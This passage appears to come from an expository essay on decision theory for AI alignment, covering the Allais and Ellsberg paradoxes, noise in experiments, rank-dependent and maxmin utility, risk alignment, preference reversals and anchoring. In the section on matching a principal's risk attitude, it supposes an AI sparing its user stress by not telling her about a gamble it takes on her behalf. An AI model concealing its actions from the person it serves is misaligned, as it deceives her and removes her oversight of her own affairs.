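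| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she takes. In both choices, the other 11 tickets offer her either $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By independence, the 89 tickets shouldn't affect which option she prefers.

This argument also assumes that she treats an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance as a 10% chance, which is the extra condition about lotteries with several stages. Mongin points out in *The Allais paradox* that her choices alone are not enough to tell whether she violates this condition or independence. Most theorists blame independence, partly because alternative theories are mathematically easier to build if they keep the condition about stages.

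### The common ratio problem

In the best-known version, someone first chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. She then chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so both probabilities are a quarter of what they were. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed the problem in 1979, 80% of participants took the sure $3,000 in the first choice, and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

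Taking the sure amount requires u(3000) > 0.80u(4000). Taking the 20% chance requires 0.20u(4000) > 0.25u(3000), and multiplying by four gives 0.80u(4000) > u(3000), which contradicts the first inequality. Making both choices violates independence again, because the options in the second choice are those in the first, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing.

### Allais's argument

Mongin shows that Allais meant the problems as an argument about how a "rational man" may behave, though textbooks usually present them as evidence about how people do behave. At a conference in Paris in 1952, leading defenders of expected utility, including the economist Paul Samuelson, had already conceded that it didn't describe real people, but defended it as a standard of rationality. Around the same time, Allais put one or more such problems to another defender, the statistician Leonard Savage, whose answers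 violated the theory.

Allais gave two reasons for the choices. A very prudent person may put special value on certainty, which only the first choice offers. The chances in a lottery may also matter in combination, so that a person values eleven tickets worth $1 million each differently depending on whether the other 89 also pay $1 million or pay nothing.

Mongin thinks these reasons make the choices defensible but not rationally required. Consistency doesn't determine how much someone should care about certainty, just as it doesn't determine how much she should care about money. If that is right, an AI can't dismiss the choices as irrational merely because they violate independence. They may still be mistakes by the person's own standards, but *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that three methods give conflicting answers about whether they are.

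### When the effects appear and when they reverse

According to Mongin, between 27% and 61% of participants violated expected utility in the first rigorous experiments on the common consequence problem. Results varied much more in later experiments. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko collected 81 experiments on this problem in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and 143 on the common ratio problem in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). They compared how many people made the usual pair of inconsistent choices with how many made the opposite pair, because a person can violate expected utility in either direction.

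| Problem | Experiments | Usual effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Both effects are more likely when the middle prize is close to the highest one, as $3,000 is to $4,000, and when the prizes are large but hypothetical. With real money, larger prizes seemed to make the common ratio pattern rarer, though the evidence was weak. The common consequence effect tends to reverse when the riskier lottery gives equal chances of the highest prize and nothing.

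The common ratio effect depends most on how far the experimenter cuts the probabilities. Cutting them to a hundredth, as Allais did, instead of a quarter raises the share of people who show the pattern by about 13 percentage points. Showing each lottery as a simple list of probabilities, instead of in stages, raises the share by about 21 points. A description in stages can make it obvious that the second choice contains the first. Some of the violations may therefore come from the way people combine probabilities, which is consistent with Mongin's point about the two conditions.

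These percentages depend on which problems researchers chose to study. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reanalyzed the same experiments and found that 42% of those on the common consequence problem used Allais's own probabilities. In the experiments that used his probabilities, people who showed the usual pattern outnumbered people who showed the opposite one by an average of 17 percentage points. In the rest, the opposite pattern was more common by 3 points. The common ratio effect averaged 30 points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and still averaged 19 points with others.

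### How noise can imitate a violation

Choice noise can produce the common ratio pattern in someone who has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Suppose a woman prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, and the difference in expected utility is 2. Under the model of noise common in reward learning, with β = 1, she takes the sure amount 88% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, to 0.5, so she takes the 25% chance of $3,000 over the 20% chance of $4,000 only 62% of the time. If her errors are independent, she shows the usual violation, choosing the sure $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000, 0.88 × 0.38 = 33% of the time. She shows the opposite violation 0.12 × 0.62 = 7% of the time. An experimenter would see a strong common ratio effect, although her preferences satisfy independence.

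If she had preferred the riskier option by the same amount, the percentages would be the other way round. Noise can therefore produce the usual effect with one set of prizes and the reverse effect with another.

Noise of this kind can change choices only so much. People who prefer the sure $3,000 still take the 25% chance of $3,000 at least half the time, and people who prefer the riskier option take the 25% chance at least as often as they take the sure amount. So in any group, the share who take the 25% chance must be at least half the share who take the sure amount. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% took the sure amount and 35% took the 25% chance, which is five points below the minimum of 40%. In a single experiment, that gap could be luck.

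### Asking for valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people to state amounts of money. In tasks like these, a participant might first state the sure amount that is as good to her as an 80% chance of $4,000. She then states the prize for which a 25% chance is as good to her as a 20% chance of $4,000. If she maximizes expected utility, the two answers should be the same apart from noise. If she has a real common ratio preference, the second should be higher.

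The study found no systematic common ratio preference. The same participants also made ordinary choices, and noise in those choices could produce the common ratio effect even among people whose valuations showed no such preference.

One test compares the average answers to the two questions, and it is fair if errors in the stated amounts average zero. Another counts how often the second answer is higher than the first. This test requires the errors in the two answers to be symmetric when taken together.

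In April 2026 the economists Echenique and Tserenjigmid objected to both tests in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They argue that noise that averages zero in utility needn't average zero in money. Suppose someone's utility for money is its square root. An 80% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 8 for her, the same as a sure $64. If noise moves this utility up or down by 1, she values the gamble at $81 or $49, for an average of $65. In the second task, a 20% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 2, and she states the prize that would make a 25% chance equally good. The same noise moves the utility to 3 or 1, so she states $144 or $16, for an average of $80. Because the second average is higher, she appears to have a common ratio preference although she has none.

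Comparing averages can mislead, as the objection shows, but in this example the bias makes the effect easier to find, so it can't explain why the 2024 experiment didn't find one. The bias would run the other way only if the noise in utility were more than four times as large in the first task as in the second. The test that counts higher and lower answers has a different weakness. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that it can give almost any result if the errors in the two tasks are related in certain ways.

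They also question the model of noise behind the dispute. Adding a random number to the utility of each lottery means that the person's preferences at any moment almost never satisfy independence. She might even choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. If her utility for each amount of money varies randomly instead, she maximizes expected utility at every moment. Her chance of taking the $3,000 option is then the same in both problems, because cutting the probabilities to a quarter multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number. Under this model, the usual comparison of choice rates is fair.

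### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a test that works for either kind of noise. It treats an option as preferred if people choose it at least half the time. It finds a violation only when the preferred option differs between the two choices. The woman in the earlier example passes because she takes the $3,000 option 88% of the time in one choice and 62% in the other. By this test, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 experiment, the figures were 10% each.

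They prove that the test is fair when everyone has the same underlying preference, but the experiments recorded the choices of groups, whose members may have different preferences. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the sure amount by 2, as she does, and 40% prefer the riskier option by 4. With the same noise, the group chooses the sure amount 54% of the time in the first problem and the $3,000 lottery 48% of the time in the second. The majority choice switches, although everyone maximizes expected utility. Mixtures like this could therefore account for some of the 41%.

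An alternative test, which allows for every possible mixture and nearly any pattern of error, rarely detects violations of expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices under prospect theory, a rival theory in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. The permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

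The researchers think the low figure of 10% in the 2024 experiment partly reflects the choice of problems. They worked out what a person who follows prospect theory would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She would show the common ratio effect in only 383 of them, all with a sure amount close to the gamble's average payout. But she would never show the reverse effect, so the choice of problems doesn't explain why the reverse effect was just as common as the usual one in the experiment.

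### Using response times

Testing individuals avoids the problem of mixed groups. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times, and inferred each student's preferences using the response-time method described earlier. The method assumes that noise in the difference between two utilities averages zero, but allows the noise to differ between pairs of lotteries.

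One common ratio problem offered students 16 Swiss francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21, and then a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21. The method established a preference in about nine out of ten pairs. Across three such problems, 9% to 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, but 52% to 65% preferred it after the probabilities were cut. On each problem, at least 37% of students must therefore have switched in the usual direction, and more than half did on two of the three.

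The common consequence effect was weaker. On two problems, the share who preferred the riskier option was 15 and 18 percentage points higher in the second choice than in the first. On the third problem, there was no significant difference.

This is the best evidence that some people really violate independence, because neither mixed groups nor more errors in one choice can explain it. The result still depends on the link between speed and strength of preference, and all the problems were close to the classic ones.

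### A wider range of problems

McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 study helps to explain the disagreement. It gave 2,102 people both Allais problems, with 20 combinations of probabilities, and asked how large a prize they would need to be indifferent between a safer and a riskier option. One combination produced these averages:

| Safer option | Riskier option | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| $15 for certain | 50% chance of the prize | $38 |
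| $15 for certain | 10% chance of the prize, 80% chance of $15 | $29 |
| 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of the prize | $33 |

If someone maximizes expected utility, all three answers should be the same, because each requires the prize to have twice the utility of $15. The first and third rows form a common ratio problem, and people showed the usual effect by accepting a smaller prize in the third row. The second and third rows form a common consequence problem, where people accepted a smaller prize when one option was certain, the reverse of what Allais described.

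The first two rows show a preference for mixtures. The riskier option in the second row is an 80% chance of getting the sure $15 and a 20% chance of playing the gamble in the first row. With a prize of $38, people on average were indifferent between the sure $15 and the gamble but preferred this mixture to either.

The common ratio effect grew as the experimenters cut the probabilities further, and it disappeared when they cut them only to 50% or 80%. The common consequence effect was small when the gamble's original chance of winning was 80% or 90%, and it strongly reversed when that chance was 30% or 50%. The preference for mixtures appeared across most of the range and was strongest when both percentages were low. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility predicts this combination of results.

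The study found both of Allais's effects in problems with numbers close to the classic ones, which agrees with the Zurich experiment. The two sides therefore disagree less about the classic problems than about how far the results extend to other problems.

These are valuations too, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid's objection applies to them. But noise of the kind they describe should raise the average stated prize most where the noise is greatest. In a separate analysis of choices, noise had the largest effect on those involving the mixture. Such noise would therefore make people seem to dislike mixtures and to show the usual common consequence effect, but the study found the opposite of both. The participants' ordinary choices followed the same patterns, and the prizes in those choices were selected so that biases in the two directions would roughly cancel.

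The liking for mixtures is harder to reconcile with Adeney's finding that people who mix lotteries usually do so because their choices are noisy. People may like mixtures only when they include a sure payment, as all the mixtures in the 2026 study did.

### How far people depart from a utility function

People differed widely, which the averages don't show. The most common combination was the one in the table (the usual common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures), but it accounted for only 14.6% of responses. Both of Allais's effects appeared in 21% of responses.

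Much of this variation is noise. McGranaghan and colleagues asked some questions twice and estimated that lasting differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in stated prizes, but only 25% to 31% of the variation in the gap between two stated prizes, which measures the departure from expected utility. An AI would therefore learn little about its principal from a single violation. If it corrected everyone for the average violation, it would often correct in the wrong direction.

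So a von Neumann–Morgenstern function at best approximates many people's choices under risk. The size of the error depends on which choices the AI uses to estimate the function and which ones it then has to make. Suppose its principal gives the average answers in the table. If the AI estimates her utility function from the first row, it will infer that she needs a 10% chance of $38 to give up a 20% chance of $15, so it will turn down a 10% chance of $35. She needs only $33, so she would take it. If the AI uses the second row instead, it will give up a sure $15 for a 50% chance of $30, which she would refuse.

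## Unknown probabilities, and what remains of utility when expected utility fails

People know every probability in the Allais problems, but not in most real choices, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with known probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended expected utility to choices with unknown probabilities. He proved that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain postulates, she acts as if she had given every event a probability and then maximized expected utility. An AI could in principle learn both her probabilities and her utilities from her choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

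### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. A person first chooses between the top two bets in this table, then between the bottom two:

| Bet on | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

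Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. If they maximize expected utility, the first choice requires

[P(red) − P(black)] × [u($100) − u($0)] > 0,

and the second requires

[P(black) − P(red)] × [u($100) − u($0)] > 0.

The two left-hand sides are the same number with opposite signs, so they can't both be positive. No combination of probabilities and utility function fits both choices.

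The pairs differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same on both bets. By Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for unknown probabilities, a shared payoff shouldn't affect which bet she prefers. But it changes which bet has known odds. Red wins with probability 1/3, and black or yellow with probability 2/3, but she doesn't know the odds of the other two bets. Uncertainty about the odds is called ambiguity, and a preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

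Ordinary caution about risk doesn't explain it. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (2025) points out that the variance of a win-or-lose bet depends only on the average probability of winning. If black's chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3 but averages 1/3, betting on black has the same variance as betting on red.

Ellsberg put his urn problems to leading decision theorists and gave them time to think. Some, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing that those choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility. A minority of people preferred bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable than the others.

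### Where the aversion comes from

Ambiguity aversion doesn't seem to be only a result of mistakes about probability, because people who are good at probability can show just as much of it. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, compared 125 students with 84 actuaries, who assess risks for a living. Participants named a color and won money if a card drawn from a deck of red and black cards matched it. Both groups valued this bet about 19% less when they didn't know the mix of cards than when they knew it was half and half.

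Earlier experiments, mostly with students, had found that people who dislike unknown odds usually also dislike known odds that come in stages, which suggested that the same mistake was behind both. Aydogan and colleagues included a two-stage bet in which a fair draw first picked a deck that was either 25% or 75% red, so the overall chance of winning was 50%. Students valued this bet 14% less than a one-stage bet with the same odds. Actuaries valued it only 2% less, a difference that could be due to chance, but they disliked the deck with unknown odds as much as the students did.

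So the actuaries' aversion wasn't a failure to combine probabilities, but it may still have been another kind of mistake. Participants picked their own color, so they could have tossed a coin to pick it and had a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. With 80% red cards, for example, the chance is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made this point against Ellsberg in 1961.

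Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested a bet in which ambiguity can raise the chance of winning but not lower it. Each of 708 Americans could win $3 if two balls drawn from an urn, with the first put back before the second draw, had the same color. With 50 red and 50 blue balls, the chance of winning is 50%. With 60 and 40 it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and it rises further as the mix becomes more uneven. An urn with an unknown mix is therefore at least as good as the even one. Yet 45% of participants valued the bet less with the unknown urn, and the average valuation was 8.5% higher with the even urn. A larger share, 55%, valued the unknown two-ball bet less than a simple one-ball bet at 50%, but that comparison also reflects any dislike of drawing two balls. The average gap is better evidence than either share, since noise alone would lead many people to value one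 of two equally good bets less.

Most participants seemed to understand that uneven urns were better. Of the 179 who valued three urns with different limits on the mix, 147 ranked them correctly. But aversion to the unknown two-ball bet had a correlation of about 0.95, after correcting for measurement error, with aversion to a one-ball bet whose known odds came in stages. Much of what looks like ambiguity aversion in the general public may therefore be a dislike of complicated bets, as it partly was among the students.

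Suspicion is another possible cause. The experimenter usually fills the urn and knows its contents, and people have good reason to be wary of betting against someone who knows more than they do. In Chen (2024), *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, participants filled one another's urns by each sending one of two symbols to everyone else. Bets on these symbols were more popular than bets on a fair coin in 14 of 16 sessions, and remained more popular in a second experiment that paid people according to their choices. But participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent. Chen accepts that they may have expected others to send the same one, which would make the odds seem better than even and could hide a small aversion to ambiguity. Earlier attempts to remove suspicion had mixed results. In one study, students built a device that filled the urn unpredictably, and most participants still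 avoided betting on that urn. In another, fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion disappeared.

An AI can't assume that its principal dislikes the unknown in general. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often seek out ambiguity when winning is unlikely. *An experiment on outcome uncertainty* (Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that people liked ambiguity when the prizes, rather than the probabilities, were unknown.

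### Weighting improvements by their probability

Someone who makes the choices Ellsberg or Allais described has no utility function whose expected value ranks her options as she does. Several theories still describe her preferences with a utility function and one other component.

In rank-dependent utility, that ingredient is a weighting function w, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Rank the outcomes of a lottery from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Its value is

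V = u(x₁) + w(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. She starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to how likely she is to get at least that much. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Weighting improvements, and not each outcome separately, ensures that she never prefers a lottery that is worse in every respect.

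In the common ratio problem, suppose her utility is the prize in thousands of dollars, and let w(0.8) = 0.6, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26. The sure $3,000 is worth 3 and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so she takes the sure amount. The 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.29 × 3 = 0.87 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, so she now takes the chance of $4,000.

The economist David Schmeidler extended this idea to unknown odds by giving weights directly to events. She makes Ellsberg's choices if red has a weight of 0.33, black 0.25, red or yellow 0.58, and black or yellow 0.67. Yellow also has a weight of 0.25 by symmetry, so the weights of black and yellow add up to only 0.5, whereas probabilities would have to add up to the 0.67 for "black or yellow".

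The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula, with a risk function r in place of w, but she offers it as an account of rational choice. While w may reflect misjudged probabilities, r describes how a person who judges probabilities correctly weighs a guaranteed minimum against the chance of something better. Buchak argues that people can reasonably differ in how they weigh these, because guaranteeing something moderately good and gambling on something very good are two ways of pursuing the same aims.

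*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B for both of them, but A takes no reservations and they have only a 50% chance of a table. Suppose going without dinner has a utility of 0, B has 1 and A has 2.4. Nate's risk function is r(p) = p, so trying A is worth 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 to him and he goes there. Kate's is r(p) = p², so trying A is worth 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 to her and she books B.

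### Assuming the worst within limits

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them, C. A person values each bet by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set:

V(bet) = min over P in C of E_P[u(bet)].

Suppose she considers anything from 20 to 40 black balls possible in Ellsberg's urn, and let u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Under maxmin, red is worth 30/90 and black only 20/90, so she bets on red. Red or yellow is worth 50/90, its value with 40 black balls, and black or yellow is worth 60/90, so she bets on black or yellow. Maxmin ranks every pair of bets, whereas Bewley's unanimity rule, with the same set of distributions, would leave both of these pairs unranked.

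The set needn't contain everything the evidence allows, here 0 to 60 black balls. Ellsberg proposed that people judge a bet by a weighted average of its expected utility under their best estimate and its lowest possible expected utility. If her best estimate is 30 black balls and she gives it a weight of two-thirds, she chooses exactly as if the range were 20 to 40.

Jabarian and Lazarus point out that maxmin doesn't fit the two-ball experiment. The worst mix for that bet is an even one, which gives a 50% chance of winning, so a maxmin chooser would never value the unknown urn below the even urn. People who valued it lower seem to dislike ambiguity itself, not only the bad odds it might hide.

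In all three theories, the size of a utility difference still matters. Squaring Kate's utilities gives 0, 1 and 5.76, which keeps her ranking of the dinners but changes her choice. Trying A would then be worth 0.25 × 5.76 = 1.44, so she would go there. Under each theory's axioms, u is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. A person can therefore violate expected utility and still have a cardinal utility function over outcomes.

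That function no longer determines what Kate chooses, since Nate has the same one and goes to a different restaurant. It also differs from the function that the lottery method from the holiday example would find. That method would place B 65% of the way from no dinner to A, instead of the correct 42%, because it treats all of Kate's caution as part of how she values the dinners.

### Matching outcomes or attitudes

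The utility-equivalence definition can now mean two things. An AI might match only Kate's utility function over outcomes and maximize its expected value, which would send her to queue at A. Or it might also match her risk function and book B. If matching her means ranking every lottery as she does, only the second AI is aligned with her.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer depends partly on the AI's role. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name represents her, and should take risks as she would. The case is less clear for an AI she uses as a tool for getting good results.

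Whether an AI must share a person's attitude to risk to be well aligned with her also depends on why she cares about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious person whose financial adviser secretly gambles her retirement savings and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She seems to have lost nothing she values if caution was only her strategy for having money, but she has lost something if she cares about the risks themselves. They suggest that if caution is only a strategy, an AI might use a different one from its user's and still be well aligned.

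The example makes this look easier than it is, because the gamble has already succeeded. When an AI has to decide, nobody knows the result, and the AI can't infer from Kate's ranking of the dinners how much security to give up for a chance of the better one. If it maximizes expected utility, it adopts Nate's strategy, which Buchak argues Kate has no obligation to share. The AI would need a reason to think her caution is an error. The second view is complicated by the possibility that Kate dislikes the stress of waiting for a table. In that case, the stress is part of the outcome and belongs in u, and an AI could spare her some of it by not telling her about the gamble.

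Matching Kate's attitude to risk also requires deciding which choices to group together. Suppose she dines out 100 times, her chances of a table are independent, and her utilities add up. Always booking B gives her a total of 100. Always trying A gives 120 on average, and the total will probably be close to that, so even with r(p) = p² the plan is worth about 113 to her. She therefore prefers B when she considers each evening alone, but prefers A as a policy for all 100. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the same conflict in saving for retirement. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably end up with much less, though she is also cautious about how much she will have in the end. An AI can't defer both to her caution about each investment and to her caution about the final amount.

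When the AI knows nothing about its principal's risk attitude, matching gives no guidance. Buchak has argued that anyone choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

### When the AI knows the odds better

An AI may have much better probabilities than the person it serves. Suppose it has counted the balls in Ellsberg's urn and found 35 black ones. She doesn't know the count, so she would bet on red. If the AI copies her choice, its chance of winning is 30/90 instead of 35/90. If it applies her maxmin rule to what it knows, C contains only one distribution, so the rule reduces to expected utility and the AI bets on black. She would presumably bet on black too if it told her the count.

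Better information may only narrow the range. If the AI can establish that there are between 28 and 36 black balls, black is the better choice at the middle of the range, but red is still better in the worst case. Her ambiguity aversion therefore affects the choice until the whole range lies on one side of 30. The AI also has to decide how to update her range. Her original range of 20 to 40 was narrower than the evidence allowed, so it reflected her confidence in her own estimate as well as her information. She may be more or less confident in the AI's estimate.

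Knowing the odds removes ambiguity but not risk aversion. Kate already knows she has a 50% chance of getting a table at A, and she still books B.

If the AI reports the odds and lets her choose, how it reports them may matter. The students valued a bet 14% less when its even odds came in stages, so someone like them may turn down a good option if the AI explains that one model gives it a 25% chance, another gives it 75%, and both are equally likely to be right. She might accept if the AI simply told her the chance is 50%. She must also trust the figure. If Chen is right that people avoid bets against someone better informed, an AI that knows more than she does will reassure her only if she believes it is working for her and not for whoever is offering the bet.

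## Checking whether preferences hold across questions, framings and time

People who value an even-odds bet less when it is played in stages are responding to the description, because the overall odds are the same. This matters for an AI that learns its principal's preferences from one kind of question and acts on them in a different situation. To check whether a preference holds, researchers ask about it in two ways, or on two days, and compare the answers. Noise in people's choices will cause some disagreement, but noise alone rarely pushes most people in the same direction. If one way of asking regularly favors one kind of option, the question is probably affecting the answer.

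### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known failure of this check comes from two psychologists, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout, such as

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

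Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. In two of the three experiments, this was the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play. Someone with a utility function should ask more for the bet she chose, but many people chose the safer bet and then asked more for the long shot.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
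|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The percentages in the third column are out of the times people chose the safer bet, and those in the fourth are out of the times they chose the long shot.

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed it. Errors don't explain the reversals either. If people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p, and make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing, then p(1 − p) can be calculated from the frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price. In the first experiment it came to 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

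Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually by too little. A bet that is almost certain to win needs only a small adjustment, but a long shot needs a large adjustment. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher, but the size of the prizes did not affect which bet they chose. Possible losses strongly affected their choices but not their prices.

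One student in the third experiment chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 all three times he saw the pair. Both bets also carried the risk of a small loss, and each paid about 385 points on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he asked 500, 650 and then 550 points for the riskier bet, and 400 each time for the safer one. An AI that learned from his prices would infer that he likes risk, since he wanted 550 points to give up the riskier bet, but one that learned from his choices would infer that he dislikes it.

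His answers also leave him open to a money pump. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, buy that bet back for 400 and start again, taking 150 points each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change any, insisting their answers showed how they really felt.

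The psychologists later repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the reversals also appeared there, even for bets that lose money on average.

### Ruling out other explanations

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that preference reversals didn't matter for economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the experimenters being psychologists, and designed experiments to remove as many of these as they could. The reversals persisted even when real money was at stake. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real incentives and 70% of the time with them, though later researchers have questioned whether the money made reversals more common.

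A reversal could still have two causes. The person might have a preference cycle, preferring the long shot to some sum of money, that sum to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. Or her preferences might be transitive and her prices wrong. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these causes by also offering a sure amount between the two prices. The student who asked 550 and 400 points could choose between each bet and a sure 475. If he takes the long shot over 475 points, and 475 points over the safer bet, he has a cycle. If he takes the 475 points over both bets, he has overpriced the long shot, because he asked 550 for something he would give up for 475.

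Only about 10% of the reversals examined were cycles. In about two-thirds, people overpriced the long shot and priced the safer bet consistently. In the remaining quarter, people underpriced the safer bet and usually overpriced the long shot as well.

This experiment also dealt with an objection to how prices are collected. To encourage honest prices, experimenters usually draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the person's price. This turns pricing into a lottery, so it may not encourage honesty in people who violate independence, as many do in the Allais problems. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman instead used the prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play. People could then get the bet they preferred by pricing it higher, but reversals were as common as before.

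How people rank two options can also change when nobody names a price. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe an earlier study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a drunk driving conviction. People who judged one candidate at a time rated the first more highly, while people who saw both preferred the second, presumably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison. Similarly, people who score a chatbot's answers one at a time during AI training may favor different answers from people who see two side by side.

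### Random numbers and orderly prices

In 2003 Ariely and colleagues showed that an obviously irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16.

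Each student's prices still made sense relative to each other. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. The arbitrary number, or anchor, shifts the general level of someone's prices but leaves them in a sensible order, a combination Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so the next experiment used something people could sample fully before pricing it, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Participants heard it for 30 seconds and considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but the gap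 between them was no smaller after nine rounds.

The order of the questions mattered too. In a version with longer noises, people who priced the 100-second noise first asked for $3.78, while people who had already priced 600 and 300 seconds asked for $2.01. Each group seems to have picked a rough figure for its first noise and then adjusted it sensibly for the others. But when participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their anchors did not affect where they ranked it.

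In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers went further and argued that people may not know whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if he paid them. The first group tended to offer money and the second to demand it, and both named larger sums for longer readings. An AI that had seen only one group's answers would know how the sums change with length, but not whether students would enjoy the reading.

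### Smaller effects in later studies

Anchors usually have much less influence than they did on the business students. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports similar experiments in a laboratory at UCLA. In the first, 79 students gave selling prices for six products. For five of the products, students with the highest anchors asked for 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest. For the sixth, a financial calculator, they asked for 2.9 times as much. The ratios in the original study were all above 2. A new group then stated the most they would pay, as participants in the original study had. The correlations with the anchors were close to zero, and the calculator's ratio fell to 0.7. The researchers found no anchoring for simple lotteries.

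They used different products and a laboratory instead of a classroom, and accept that these changes might explain the difference. In 2014 Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and also found a weaker effect than the original study had.

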